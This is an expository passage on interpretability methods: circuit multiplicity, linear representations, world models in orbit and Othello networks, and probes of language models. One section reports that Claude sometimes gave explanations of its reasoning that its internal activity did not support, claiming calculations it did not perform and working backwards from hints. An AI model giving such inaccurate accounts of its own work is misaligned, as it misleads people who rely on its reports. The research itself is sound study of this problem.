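In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether complete access to a network removes the ambiguity that troubles psychologists. They used a network small enough to search exhaustively. It had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1 and 0 otherwise.

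They tried the two strategies that researchers normally use. One starts by looking for a *circuit*, a part of the network that still works when everything else is removed. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR without error. They then interpreted each circuit by treating its units as logic gates, requiring each gate's values to be consistent with the activity of its unit and of the units feeding into it. On average, each circuit had 535.8 valid interpretations, for a total of more than 45,000.

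Suppose a unit's activity for the four possible inputs is 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9. The same unit can be read as several different logic gates, depending on where the researcher sets the cutoff between activity that counts as 0 and activity that counts as 1.

| Inputs | Activity | Line at 0.25 | Line at 0.5 | Line at 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0.4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
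| 1, 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Interpretation | | OR | Copy of the first input | AND |

The other strategy starts with an algorithm and looks for places in the network that hold its intermediate results. For example, XOR can be written as "a or b, but not both" or as "a without b, or b without a". To test whether some units hold the value of "a or b", a researcher runs the network on 0, 0 but replaces the activity of those units with their activity from a run on 0, 1. Under the first formula, the output should change from 0 to 1. An algorithm and its proposed location are a perfect match if the network's output equals the algorithm's after every such swap. Méloux and colleagues tested two of 56 possible algorithms and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

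The swaps are interventions, and interventions distinguished the behaviourally equivalent brain circuits in the discussion of feedback. Here they ruled out many candidates, but both algorithms were consistent with the results of the swaps as well as with the outputs.

As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit strategy and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm strategy. No network had only one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates. The team also trained a bigger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

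Some of these explanations can be true together. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they propose different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different places, but a network may contain two copies of a mechanism. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) discusses this case. If pathways A and B can each do the job alone, a circuit containing only A passes the usual test, and so does one containing only B. Disabling one component at a time in the full network refutes the claim that A is solely responsible, which wrongly predicts that the network will fail without A.

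The result for one neuron with three readings is harder to dismiss, and so is a problem described in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025). To match an algorithm to a network, researchers need a rule that translates the network's activity into the algorithm's states. If they allow arbitrarily complicated rules, almost any algorithm will match almost any network. With flexible rules, the swapping test gave more than 80 per cent agreement even for untrained networks with random weights. Anderson's proof about mental images relied on the same freedom. The test is informative only if researchers restrict the rules before they see the results.

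The problem also occurs in real language models, though tiny networks may exaggerate it. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports tests on three model families. The researchers took the groups of neurons that a standard demonstration would present as the cause of an answer and tested every subset. Alternative explanations were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low, and less common when it was high. Setting neurons to zero also led to completely different conclusions about the same neurons than replacing their activity with activity from another input. Each method assumes something about what it means for a neuron to be "off", so interventions need linking assumptions just as response times do.

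*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) likewise found that circuits changed with analytic choices that a careful researcher could defend either way. These circuits were not functionally interchangeable, although the paper cites other work in which different circuits did perform the same computation.

### Accepting several explanations or demanding more

Méloux and colleagues describe two ways to respond. One is to accept that there are many explanations and ask only that an explanation be useful, for example by predicting the network's outputs or letting engineers control them. Physicists already accept something similar, since the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of mechanics describe a system in different terms but make identical predictions.

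That comparison is reassuring only if the explanations agree about everything that matters. The two versions of mechanics agree on every possible experiment, but two explanations of a network may agree only on the interventions already tried. It will matter which explanation is right if an engineer relies on one to predict the effect of a new intervention.

Alternatively, researchers could make the criteria stricter. Preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate in the XOR experiments, and Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra unit is a good reason to reject an otherwise different account. They are more hopeful about combining several independent criteria, and about requiring an explanation to cover all of the network's states and give a causal reason for anything it leaves out.

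*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) offers a stricter criterion. Researchers usually find a circuit using a set of examples, such as photographs of crocodiles, and changing a few of them can change the circuit. The new method repeats the search on many random subsets of the examples. It keeps only the components that nearly every search includes, and makes no claim about those on which the searches disagree. If each search drops each photograph with a probability of 0.9, and more than 90 per cent of the searches must agree about a component, the method guarantees, with high confidence, that adding, removing or replacing any four photographs would not change the decision about that component. The crocodile circuit kept units that responded to teeth and lost one that responded to birds. Certified circuits were generally smaller and more accurate on unfamiliar pictures.

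This removes explanations that depend on accidents in the data, but it does not guarantee that only one explanation remains. If a network contains two equally good circuits and the search always favours the same one, the result will be stable, but the search will never find the other circuit.

### Features as directions

Many claims about neural networks are less specific than a description of a circuit. One of the most popular is the *linear representation hypothesis*, which holds that networks represent features of their input as directions in the space of their internal activity. For example, in some word embeddings the step from "king" to "queen" is roughly the same as the step from "man" to "woman". *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted 2 new papers that used the term in 2022 and 447 in 2025, and asked whether the idea should be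 called a hypothesis.

Whether the linear representation hypothesis can be falsified depends on the version. The strong version, that networks represent all features as directions, is easy to refute, and researchers have done so. Some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and some represent the numbers they add as a spiral. The weak version is just that some features are directions. Popper considered existential claims of this kind irrefutable. A defender can answer any counterexample by saying that it was not one of the features in question.

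Whether a feature can be found in a network can depend on how the feature is defined. Researchers trained a network on records of moves in the board game Othello, then used *probes*, simple classifiers that predict a piece of information from a network's internal activity. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece were right only 62 to 75 per cent of the time. Accuracy rose to 99 per cent when the probes instead predicted whether the piece belonged to the current player or the opponent. The researchers had redefined the feature after a failure, but the change seems legitimate because the new claim was as precise as the old one and could have failed in the same way.

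Lee and colleagues propose that every claim of this kind should specify one model, one location inside it, one feature, one dataset and a tolerated amount of error. Results can depend heavily on the choice of data. For example, one well-known set of word embeddings solved 75 per cent of the analogies in one test and fewer than 30 per cent in a larger one.

They also want researchers to say whether they mean that the feature is present or that the network uses it. A successful linear probe shows that the feature is present, but to show that the network uses it, a researcher has to change the representation and get the predicted change in the output.

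The adding networks illustrate both points. Suppose the feature is the size of the number a, on a scale from 0 to 58. A linear probe cannot read this accurately from a single circle with k = 1, because 58 and 0 are next to each other on the circle. But if the feature is the identity of a, a linear probe with a separate score for each of the 59 numbers can read it perfectly from the same circle. We can therefore test the claim that the network represents the number a linearly only after specifying which feature we mean.

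Model A's embeddings had three extra circles besides the main ones. A probe could have read the input numbers from these extra circles too, but removing them lowered the network's accuracy only from 100 to 99.7 per cent. Zhong and colleagues suspect they were left over from an earlier stage of training, when the network still needed them.

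## Whether a network that predicts orbits has learned Newton's laws

In the 17th century Johannes Kepler discovered that each planet moves in an ellipse with the sun at one focus. This allowed him to predict where planets would be, but not to explain why they moved that way. Isaac Newton's laws explained the motion and also applied to many other problems. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a neural network trained to predict orbits learns only to make predictions, as Kepler could, or also learns something like Newton's laws.

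A network could predict a planet's next position by fitting an ellipse to its past positions and continuing along it. Alternatively, it could calculate the star's pull from the planet's current position and use this to update the planet's motion. A network that uses the second method has a Newtonian *world model*, meaning an internal model of the process that generates its data.

### Ten million solar systems

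Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one to ten planets, and left out the planets' slight pull on one another. They recorded positions every week in half of the systems and every six months in the rest. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins so a transformer could predict the next position much as a chatbot predicts the next word.

The transformer's predictions for new solar systems accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in position. Its average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller one step ahead, and about 1,000 times smaller a hundred steps ahead, than the error from assuming that the planet stays put. But an ellipse-fitting network could have predicted the orbits just as well, so the close fit does not favour the Newtonian account.

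### Testing a network by retraining it

Vafa and colleagues' main test is the *inductive bias probe*. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to prefer some answers over others when its examples are consistent with several. The researchers briefly retrain copies of the network on small new tasks and record how each copy answers unfamiliar inputs. Unlike the probes described earlier, this one does not read internal activity.

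They also used the test on a much simpler world, in which a walker starts at position 1 on a line and can move left, move right or stay. Consider four sequences of moves:

- A: right, left (ends at position 1)
- B: stay, stay (ends at position 1)
- C: right, stay (ends at position 2)
- D: stay, right (ends at position 2)

Each task randomly labels each position 0 or 1. Suppose the researchers retrain three networks on A and D only. The first network's answers depend on the walker's position, the second's depend on the first move in the sequence, and the third's don't depend on the input. The table gives their answers to A, B, C and D, in that order.

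| Answers depend on | Both positions labelled 0 | Labels 0 and 1 | Labels 1 and 0 | Both positions labelled 1 | Same position, same answer | Different positions, different answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 0000 | 0011 | 1100 | 1111 | 8 of 8 | 8 of 16 |
| First move | 0000 | 0101 | 1010 | 1111 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 16 |
| Nothing | 0000 | 0000 | 1111 | 1111 | 8 of 8 | 0 of 16 |

The first two networks get A and D right in every task, so only their answers to B and C distinguish them.

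The last two columns give the test's two scores before rescaling. The *same-state score* is the share of same-state pairs that get the same answer, and the *different-state score* is the share of different-state pairs that get different answers. Even the first network gives different answers for only half of the different-state pairs, because random labels often match. Vafa and colleagues therefore rescale the scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. On that scale the first network scores 1 and 1, the second 0 and 0.5, and the third 1 and 0. Both scores are necessary because the same-state score alone would not distinguish the third network from the first.

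Five types of network were trained on walks along a line with five positions. Every network's preferred next move was always legal, but the transformer scored only 0.48 for same states and 0.68 for different states. The LSTM, an older design, scored highest, with 0.78 and 0.92. Scores were higher when the line had fewer positions.

An orbit's state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. These numbers vary continuously, so two orbits are rarely in the same state. Vafa and colleagues instead used 100 tasks in which the right answer was a weighted sum of the numbers in the state. They compared the transformer with an "oracle", a simple program that received the true state. The transformer often gave different answers for orbits in similar states and similar answers for orbits in very different states.

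### Forces and formulas

In a more direct test, Vafa and colleagues retrained the transformer to predict the force on a planet. Under Newton's law, this force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The transformer was given 1 per cent of the true forces along the orbits of our solar system, and it predicted the forces at the remaining points poorly.

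They then retrained it to predict the strength of the force in thousands of other systems. To find out what law its answers followed, they used *symbolic regression*, a computer search for a formula that fits a set of numbers. They ran the search on five samples of predictions and got five different formulas, including these:

| Source of the predictions | Formula for the force |
|---|---|
| Transformer, second sample | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
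| Transformer, fourth sample | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Transformer, fifth sample | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |
| Oracle, all five samples | m₁m₂/r² |

Two of these three formulas for the transformer leave out distance. Vafa and colleagues suggest that the transformer behaves as if it used a different law for each sample. The formulas are weak evidence for that. Symbolic regression always returns some formula, and if the predictions follow no simple law, the formula it returns may depend on chance features of the sample. The oracle's results do show that the search could find Newton's law when the predictions were good.

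The oracle received each planet's mass, which the transformer could not infer from the positions because a light planet's own mass has almost no effect on its orbit. This advantage does not seem to explain the oracle's better results. In the first force test, the researchers rescaled the forces within each orbit, which removed the effect of the masses. In the second, the retraining data included two force values from every test system, enough to work out the missing constant. The researchers also trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, and it did no better.

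### A board inside an Othello network

Earlier work on the board game Othello seemed to support the opposite conclusion. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. It received only lists of squares, with no information about the board or the rules. The move it ranked highest was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time. When they removed from the training data every game that began with one particular opening move, out of the four possible, the error rate was still 0.02 per cent, so the network had not simply memorised games.

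They then trained probes to read the colour of each square from the network's internal activity. The best nonlinear probes were right 98.3 per cent of the time, compared with about 75 per cent for probes of an untrained network. Linear probes also worked well once researchers coded discs as "mine" and "theirs" instead of black and white (see the discussion of linear representations).

*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares the linear probes with a baseline that uses only where players have placed discs and ignores the colour changes. Linear probes for black and white do worse than this baseline, but those for "mine" and "theirs" close 92 per cent of the gap between the baseline and perfect accuracy. The "mine" and "theirs" probes are therefore detecting the results of colour changes, which are the hard part of tracking an Othello board.

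Li and colleagues also changed the activity so that the probe's output showed a different colour for one disc. If the network used this internal board to choose moves, its predictions should have changed to the legal moves on the altered board. They did, averaging 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 when the researchers left the activity alone. The method worked even for boards that no legal game could produce. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, got the same effect just by adding a "mine" or "theirs" direction to the activity.

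These edits could have falsified the claim about an internal board, because if the network had a readable board but didn't use it, editing the board would have left the moves unchanged. Li and colleagues had to edit several layers in turn, because later layers otherwise drew on information from before the edit. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) points out that editing a single layer still had some effect, and suggests that the network builds its board gradually while already using it.

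### How both findings can be true

Vafa and colleagues applied their retraining test to Othello as well, and retrained networks to answer three questions about the board: which colour has more discs, whether black has more in the top or the bottom half, and whether black has more along the edges.

| Transformer | Same-state score | Different-state score | More discs | Top or bottom | Edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
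| Not trained on games | 0.71 | 0.84 | 75.4% | 85.5% | 96.7% |
| Trained on games | 0.70 | 0.62 | 95.6% | 96.5% | 99.6% |

According to the two scores, training on games gave the transformer no tendency to use the board in new tasks. But the trained transformer learned to answer all three questions about the board better than an untrained one did, and the first much better.

Vafa and colleagues report a strong correlation between accuracy on these questions and a ratio that combines the two scores, but they omit the plus or minus signs. The correlations calculated from the published scores are −0.48, −0.65 and −0.96, so networks with a higher ratio did worse on the new questions. An untrained recurrent network had by far the highest ratio and was the least accurate on the question about edges. The Othello scores are therefore a doubtful guide to whether a network can use its knowledge of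 the board in new ways.

The design of the tasks may explain this. Each board's label was random, so two boards that differed by one disc were as likely to have opposite labels as two very different boards. A network that represents the board square by square would probably give similar boards the same answer, which would lower its different-state score even if its internal board were perfect. All the test boards also came from the first ten moves of games where players made the same ten moves in different orders, so many were alike.

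The two sets of experiments also test different claims. Li and colleagues' edits show that the network uses a representation of the board when it predicts moves. The retraining test measures whether the network relies on that representation when it learns another task. It could instead rely on other information that its activity may contain, such as the order of the moves.

Vafa and colleagues suggest that the networks group boards by their legal moves. The transformer was less likely to tell two different boards apart if they allowed the same moves, scoring 0.46 compared with 0.63 for pairs that allowed different moves. When the researchers retrained a network to draw the board, it often drew a wrong board that allowed the same legal moves as the correct one.

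Nanda and colleagues had already found something similar in Li's network. From about the middle of a game, the network often computed the legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where its internal board was fully correct. It may have a shortcut for nearly full boards, where most empty squares are legal moves. But editing the internal board late in the game still changed the network's moves, so it was still using the board.

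Other researchers have found that the network computes the state of the board from many local rules. For example, one neuron marks three squares as the opponent's when a player has just taken square A4 and the next two squares in the row are occupied. This rule does not carry over to other parts of the board, and its output is sometimes wrong until later layers correct it. A network can therefore represent the board accurately without containing anything like a compact statement of the rules.

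Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, found that seven language models trained on Othello also developed an internal representation of the board. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, fed illegal moves to Li's network and found that linear probes could distinguish these from legal moves and identify the broken rule. They did not test whether the network uses this information, so the result shows only that the information is present.

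The training data also matter. Cao and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which Vafa's group tested a network trained on real championship games. Unlike the one trained on random games, this network sometimes accepted a move after one opening but rejected the same move after another opening that led to the same board. It also produced mostly invalid games when the researchers replaced even a small share of its moves with other legal ones.

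### What a failure after retraining refutes

Retraining changes the network, so a poor result afterwards may not show what it had learned before. To predict how retrained copies of a network with a Newtonian world model will perform, researchers must assume that the network would build on that model when it learns a new task from a few examples.

Vafa and colleagues partly avoid this problem by defining a foundation model as a learning algorithm. Their claim is then about how the network learns, which retraining tests directly. But the further conclusion that the original network contained nothing Newtonian still requires the assumption.

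*Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (Park, 2026) gives a good reason to doubt that a network lacks a world model just because it fails to apply new learning to other tasks. Park trained a transformer on seven kinds of geometry question about 5,075 real cities, identified only by code numbers. Although the network never received the cities' coordinates, its internal activity formed a recognisable map of the world. Park then invented 100 cities in the Atlantic and retrained the network on questions about them, using one kind of question at a time. Retraining on angles also enabled it to answer other kinds of question about the new cities, but retraining on distances enabled it to answer only distance questions about them. Both rounds of retraining started from the same map, so the failure with distances does not show that the map was missing.

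In a similar case, Vafa and colleagues gave three language models from 2025 a planet's positions at 450 points in time and the strength of the force at ten of those points, without saying that these ten values were forces. Most of the models' estimates for the other points were poor. Newton's law was certainly in the models' training data, and they could have stated it if asked, so a system that has learned the law can still fail this kind of test.

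Retraining can still provide evidence about a network's internal model. Gupta and Leslie (2025), in *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance*, trained transformers on Rubik's Cubes and found that the more accurately probes could read the cube's state from a network, the more that network gained from later training. If this holds more widely, a network that gains little from retraining is less likely to have a good internal model, though it could still have one.

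The choice of tasks is another difficulty. In the walking and Othello tests, the scores depend only on which inputs share a state, so a network's way of encoding that state doesn't affect them. The encoding can affect scores in the orbit test, because its tasks are weighted sums of positions, velocities and masses. The same orbit can also be described by the size, shape and direction of its ellipse and the planet's place on it. A network that encodes orbits this way might have all the necessary information but do badly on Newtonian sums and well on questions about ellipses.

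The scores also depend on the number of examples used for retraining. When Vafa and colleagues increased the number of Othello examples from 10 to 500, the transformer's same-state score fell from 0.86 to 0.58 and its different-state score rose from 0.36 to 0.85. Researchers who use such scores to refute a claim should therefore choose the number of examples in advance and justify the choice.

The force test is more convincing because force is central to Newton's theory, and a network that already tracked the quantities in his law should not need many examples to learn to predict force. The transformer failed several versions of this test, so it probably does not use Newton's laws to make its predictions, though the failures do not rule out that it does.

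### Newton with a short memory

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, investigated why the orbit network had failed and whether different training would help. They first examined how it represented positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided space into bins, so the network started with no information about which bins were adjacent, and it had learned this only roughly. The best linear prediction of the true coordinates from its embeddings accounted for 86 per cent of their variation. Liu and colleagues argue that a network that represents space this poorly could not calculate distances reliably, and so could not calculate gravity.

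They trained new transformers on exact coordinates, adding small random errors to the past positions so that the networks would learn to recover from their own mistakes. They also varied how many past positions a network could use. Predicting the next position with Newton's laws takes only the last two if the time between them is short, because two positions are enough to estimate velocity.

| What a linear probe tried to read | Network using 2 positions | Network using 100 positions |
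|---|---|---|
| Force | 0.999 | About 0.9 |
| Size and shape of the ellipse | About 0.9 | 0.998 |

The figures are the share of variation that the best probe explained. Liu and colleagues concluded that a short memory produces a Newtonian network and a long memory a Keplerian one. The Keplerian network predicted orbits more accurately, because fitting a curve to many points reduces the effect of errors in any one of them. Anyone choosing the network with the best predictions would therefore have chosen the less Newtonian one.

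This shows that the earlier failure was not inevitable for transformers, but it is weaker evidence that the new network calculates forces. Suppose a planet's coordinate is 10 at one step and 13 at the next. With no force it would then reach 16, so a prediction of 15 implies that the force pulled the planet back by about 1. A probe that can read the two past positions and the prediction can therefore estimate the force by subtraction, whether or not the network used it. An intervention like the Othello edits would be a better test. If the network uses the force, doubling its internal value should make the predicted path bend about twice as much.

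Liu and colleagues also used the same central mass for every orbit, so their network never had to learn how force depends on mass. Because they relied on probes, their results do not show how the network would do on Vafa's retraining test.

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, tested a network's internal laws of motion without retraining it. They studied systems that control simple simulated devices, such as a pendulum or a pole balanced on a cart. These systems have a separate part that predicts their next internal state from the current one and the chosen action. They let this part predict ahead without new observations, then compared its predictions with the internal states the system formed from observations of what actually happened.

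Some systems controlled their devices well even though these predictions went wrong within a few steps. In one type of system, the researchers removed the parts that choose actions and estimate rewards, and planned using only the part that makes predictions. The versions that worked from camera images then did much worse on the pendulum and the cart, so the removed parts had evidently been compensating for the poor predictions. In a separate simulation, the researchers added errors to the predicted motion but not to the representation of the current state. Probes could still read the state perfectly, so accurate probe readings do not show that a system has the right laws of motion.

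### Two networks that draw the same skull

Two networks that give the same output for every input may still respond differently to changes in their weights. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* with networks that each draw a single picture. Each network takes a pixel's location as input and outputs that pixel's colour, so the finished picture shows the network's entire behaviour.

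One of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by choosing their favourites from a set of 15. The site made random changes to the networks behind those pictures to produce the next set. Over many generations, users arrived at a slightly lopsided skull. Kumar and colleagues converted the network behind it into a standard layered form that made the same calculations. They then gave a second network the same layout but random weights, and trained it in the ordinary way to copy the skull, producing a picture that looks identical to the first.

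Each unit's activity across all the pixels also forms a picture, and these pictures show how each network built up the skull. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers, and separate units corresponded to features such as the eyes and mouth. The trained network produced a patchwork of irregular patterns that became symmetrical only in the final layer.

The researchers then varied one weight at a time. In the bred network, varying one weight opened and closed the mouth and varying another made the skull wink, while the rest of the picture stayed mostly intact. In the trained network, changing any weight distorted the skull in ways that made no visual sense.

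This test could distinguish shared machinery from separate machinery. If the same machinery draws both sides of the face, changing it should alter both sides together. If each side has its own, changes should usually be lopsided. The wink shows that even the bred network has some machinery for one side only.

Kumar and colleagues chose which examples to print, but they also published the results for every weight. They considered whether the trained network might be equally orderly in some combination of units that nobody had looked at. Changing many weights at once in random directions gave the same contrast, which makes such hidden order less likely.

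The bred network may be orderly because of how it was bred. Picbreeder's users repeatedly chose among altered versions of a picture, which would favour networks that still drew something recognisable after a change. Ordinary training rewarded the second network only for matching the finished skull. Kumar and colleagues suspect that large language models are similarly disordered inside, and that this makes them worse at learning and at producing new ideas. The skull network is only an analogy, since a language model learns from a vast range of text rather than one picture.

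## What language models' answers show about their methods, knowledge and motives

The networks that drew the skull were small enough for researchers to vary every weight and look at the results. Language models have billions of weights, so people mostly judge them by what they write. They use a model's answers to infer how it reached them, what it knows and what it is trying to achieve.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

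Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model that Anthropic released in October 2024, answers 95 when asked to add 36 and 59. When asked how it got the answer, it says that it added the ones to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. The correct answer is consistent with this explanation, but also with other methods. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) raises the possibility that Claude had memorised enormous tables of sums.

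*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced a different method. A single unit in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, which makes its activity hard to interpret, so the team trained a *replacement model* to imitate part of Claude's activity using 30 million units called features. Only a few features are active at any moment, and many respond to one recognisable thing, such as a number ending in 6. For each question, the team calculated how strongly the active features influenced one another and the answer. They then removed the weakest connections and grouped similar features by hand.

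To label the features a language model uses for addition, researchers recorded each feature's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They found two parallel paths. For 36 + 59, one path estimates that a number near 36 plus a number near 60 comes to about 92. The other uses a memorised table for single digits, in which 6 and 9 give a sum ending in 5. Together, the paths give 95, the only number close to 92 that ends in 5.

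The same features were active in the conversation where Claude gave its explanation, so it had not switched to carrying there. The explanation was partly right, since Claude does use the fact that 6 and 9 make a number ending in 5, but the team found nothing that corresponded to carrying the 1. They suggest that Claude learned to explain addition by imitating people's written explanations, and learned to add by a separate process. Sternberg's students similarly reported a silent rehearsal that was too slow to account for their response times.

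Researchers have to check a model's account of its own method, as they would its other outputs, because only some of Claude's explanations are accurate. When a problem required the square root of 0.64, Claude's written steps matched its internal activity, which included finding the square root of 64. But when a problem required the cosine of a large number, Claude claimed to have done a calculation, and Anthropic found no trace of it. When given a hint about the answer, Claude sometimes worked backwards to find steps that would lead to it.

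### Testing the two paths

The paths belong to the replacement model, so they are only a hypothesis about Claude until someone tests them on Claude. In a simpler example, Claude completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have memorised this, but the tracing suggested that it also goes from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the features for Texas with features for California, Claude answered "Sacramento", which a memorised link from Dallas to Austin could not have produced.

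In the addition problem, the team suppressed the features for a number ending in 6. The last-digit path failed, but the estimate of about 92 remained mostly intact, and Claude answered 98. Suppressing the features for approximate size disrupted the estimate but not the last-digit path. This is a double dissociation, and because the researchers chose which features to suppress, they knew much more about the damage than a neurologist usually does.

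The answer 98 does not obviously count against carrying. The team pointed out that the last digit is what Claude would get by adding 9 to 9, but anyone who adds 39 and 59 by carrying also gets 98. The two-path account does not by itself predict 98, because the number nearest to 92 that ends in 8 is 88. The team attributed the 9 in the tens place to other features for the size of the sum. When they suppressed the 9 in 59 instead, Claude answered 91, although adding 6 to 6 would give a last digit of 2.

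A better test would give the last-digit path two digits that leave nothing to carry, such as 1 and 2, without changing anything else:

| Last digits | Carrying predicts | Two paths predict |
|---|---|---|
| 6 and 9 | 95 | 95 |
| 9 and 9 | 98 | 98 or 88, depending on how precise the estimate is |
| 1 and 2 | 83 | 93 |

Without a test like this, the case against carrying depends mainly on evidence from inside Claude, where the estimate remained after the last digit was lost. Lindsey and colleagues warn that the intervention itself makes some internal effects match the traced paths. They regard changes in Claude's answers as the most important check.

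Better evidence that Claude doesn't just look up whole sums comes from a journal citation. The feature for 6 + 9 was also active when Claude predicted the year of volume 36 of *Polymer*. The journal began in 1960, so the right year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the team replaced this feature with the one for 9 + 9, Claude predicted 1998. A table of memorised sums would not explain why the same feature affects a citation, though nobody yet knows what makes Claude use addition there.

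The method gave the team a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the questions they tried, and the examples they published are successes. The replacement model's average error in reproducing Claude's activity was about 22 per cent, and even where it matches the activity it may do so by a different mechanism. It also copies Claude's attention without explaining it. For example, when Claude answered a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the tracing showed that it chose option B because a feature had marked B as correct, but not how Claude had worked out that B was correct.

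### A model that always answered yes

*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) tested whether a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, could tell if a conclusion followed from given premises. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and the rest differed from a valid conclusion by a single change in meaning, such as an added "not". The model answered YES every time, so it was right half the time.

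A linear probe could tell valid from invalid conclusions using the model's internal activity, with an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.964, although these answers alone would suggest that the model could not tell them apart. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen valid conclusion scores higher than a randomly chosen invalid one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The researchers tested the probe only on logical structures that were absent from its training data.

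Most of this information had also reached the model's own output scores. The *margin* is the logit for YES minus the logit for NO, and the model answers YES whenever the margin is above zero. The margins had an AUC of 0.887, but all 1,200 were above zero. Six invented conclusions show how this can happen:

| Conclusion | Margin | Answer with cutoff at 0 | Answer with cutoff at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
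| Valid | 9 | YES | YES |
| Valid | 7 | YES | YES |
| Invalid | 6 | YES | YES |
| Valid | 5 | YES | YES |
| Invalid | 3 | YES | NO |
| Invalid | 2 | YES | NO |

A valid conclusion can be paired with an invalid one in nine ways, and the valid one has the higher margin in eight of them, so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Moving the cutoff from 0 to 4 raises the number of correct answers from three to five out of six. Villuri and colleagues adjusted the cutoff for the real margins in the same way, choosing it on 29 logical structures and testing it on the thirtieth. Accuracy rose from 50 to 81 per cent.

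Four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect, raising accuracy to 81.4 per cent. They lowered the margins until about half were below zero, but kept them in largely the same order. So the examples seem to have corrected a bias towards YES more than they taught the model logic.

So bad answers do not refute the claim that a model contains the information needed for good ones. Whether its behaviour hides that information depends on how much of the behaviour an observer can see. The word YES alone reveals nothing, but an observer who also sees the logits can learn most of what the probe can detect. An observer who can change the prompt can learn this without the probe or the logits.

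Adding "not" to a sentence can make it sound odd whatever the premises are, so the probe could have succeeded by detecting odd sentences. When the researchers removed the premises, a probe still had an AUC of 0.817. But some of the invalid conclusions used the same words as the valid ones with the roles swapped, and for these the AUC was 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them. This difference is the best evidence that the model's activity reflects what follows from the premises.

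The researchers also described an ant's moves on a grid and asked whether the ant ended up at a particular position. The small model again always answered YES. The probe's AUC was 0.704 for paths of two or three moves, but only 0.581 for paths of four to six. The weak result on longer paths matters because a method that found hidden knowledge behind every bad answer could not rule anything out.

More internal information does not guarantee better answers either. A version of the model with 8 billion weights had probe scores as high as one with 4 billion, but only 84.8 per cent of its written answers were right, compared with 93.2 per cent for the smaller version. The main reason was that 113 of the larger version's 1,200 replies contained neither YES nor NO.

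These results show that the information is present in the model, but they don't establish that the model uses it. Something related to validity evidently affects the margin, but it isn't necessarily the pattern that the probe detects. Li and colleagues tested this kind of question for the Othello board by changing the pattern. Villuri and colleagues did not, and they describe their probes as only correlational.

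### A probe that found nothing

A probe can also miss information that is there. In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) had the model Gemma-4-31B read the rules of a small network of paths and choose between two opening moves. Sion tested whether the model's activity just before its answer showed where the move it didn't choose would have led.

Sion fixed the probe and the standard for success in advance, then opened the test data once. Each test used a pair of related worlds. To succeed, the probe had to pick out the second state on the unchosen path from six candidates in both worlds. Random guessing would succeed on 2.8 per cent of pairs (one in 36). The probe succeeded on 2.0 per cent of 293 pairs, while a simple program that used only seven features of the text and the model's choice succeeded on 19.5 per cent.

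The probe's failure to find the other path is very weak evidence that the model had no representation of it, and Sion did not draw that conclusion. Later checks showed that the probe could not reliably do an easier task, identifying states on the chosen path whose names appeared in the prompt. The probe represented each candidate state by the fixed embeddings of its name, which contained no information about where the name occurred in the rules.

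A second kind of probe used the model's activity as it processed each name, and succeeded in up to 69 per cent of pairs. This result was ambiguous because only two states lay two moves from the start, one on each path. A probe that detected the one on the chosen path could therefore identify the other by elimination, and a control that did this scored 81.8 per cent.

Sion then built pairs of worlds in which elimination would not work. Suppose the unchosen path leads to either R or S. In one world R continues to a reward and S to a dead end, and in the other world they swap. The model's choice and its recorded activity for the names R and S are identical in both worlds. A probe that relied only on these would give the same answer in both worlds, so it would be right in only one of them.

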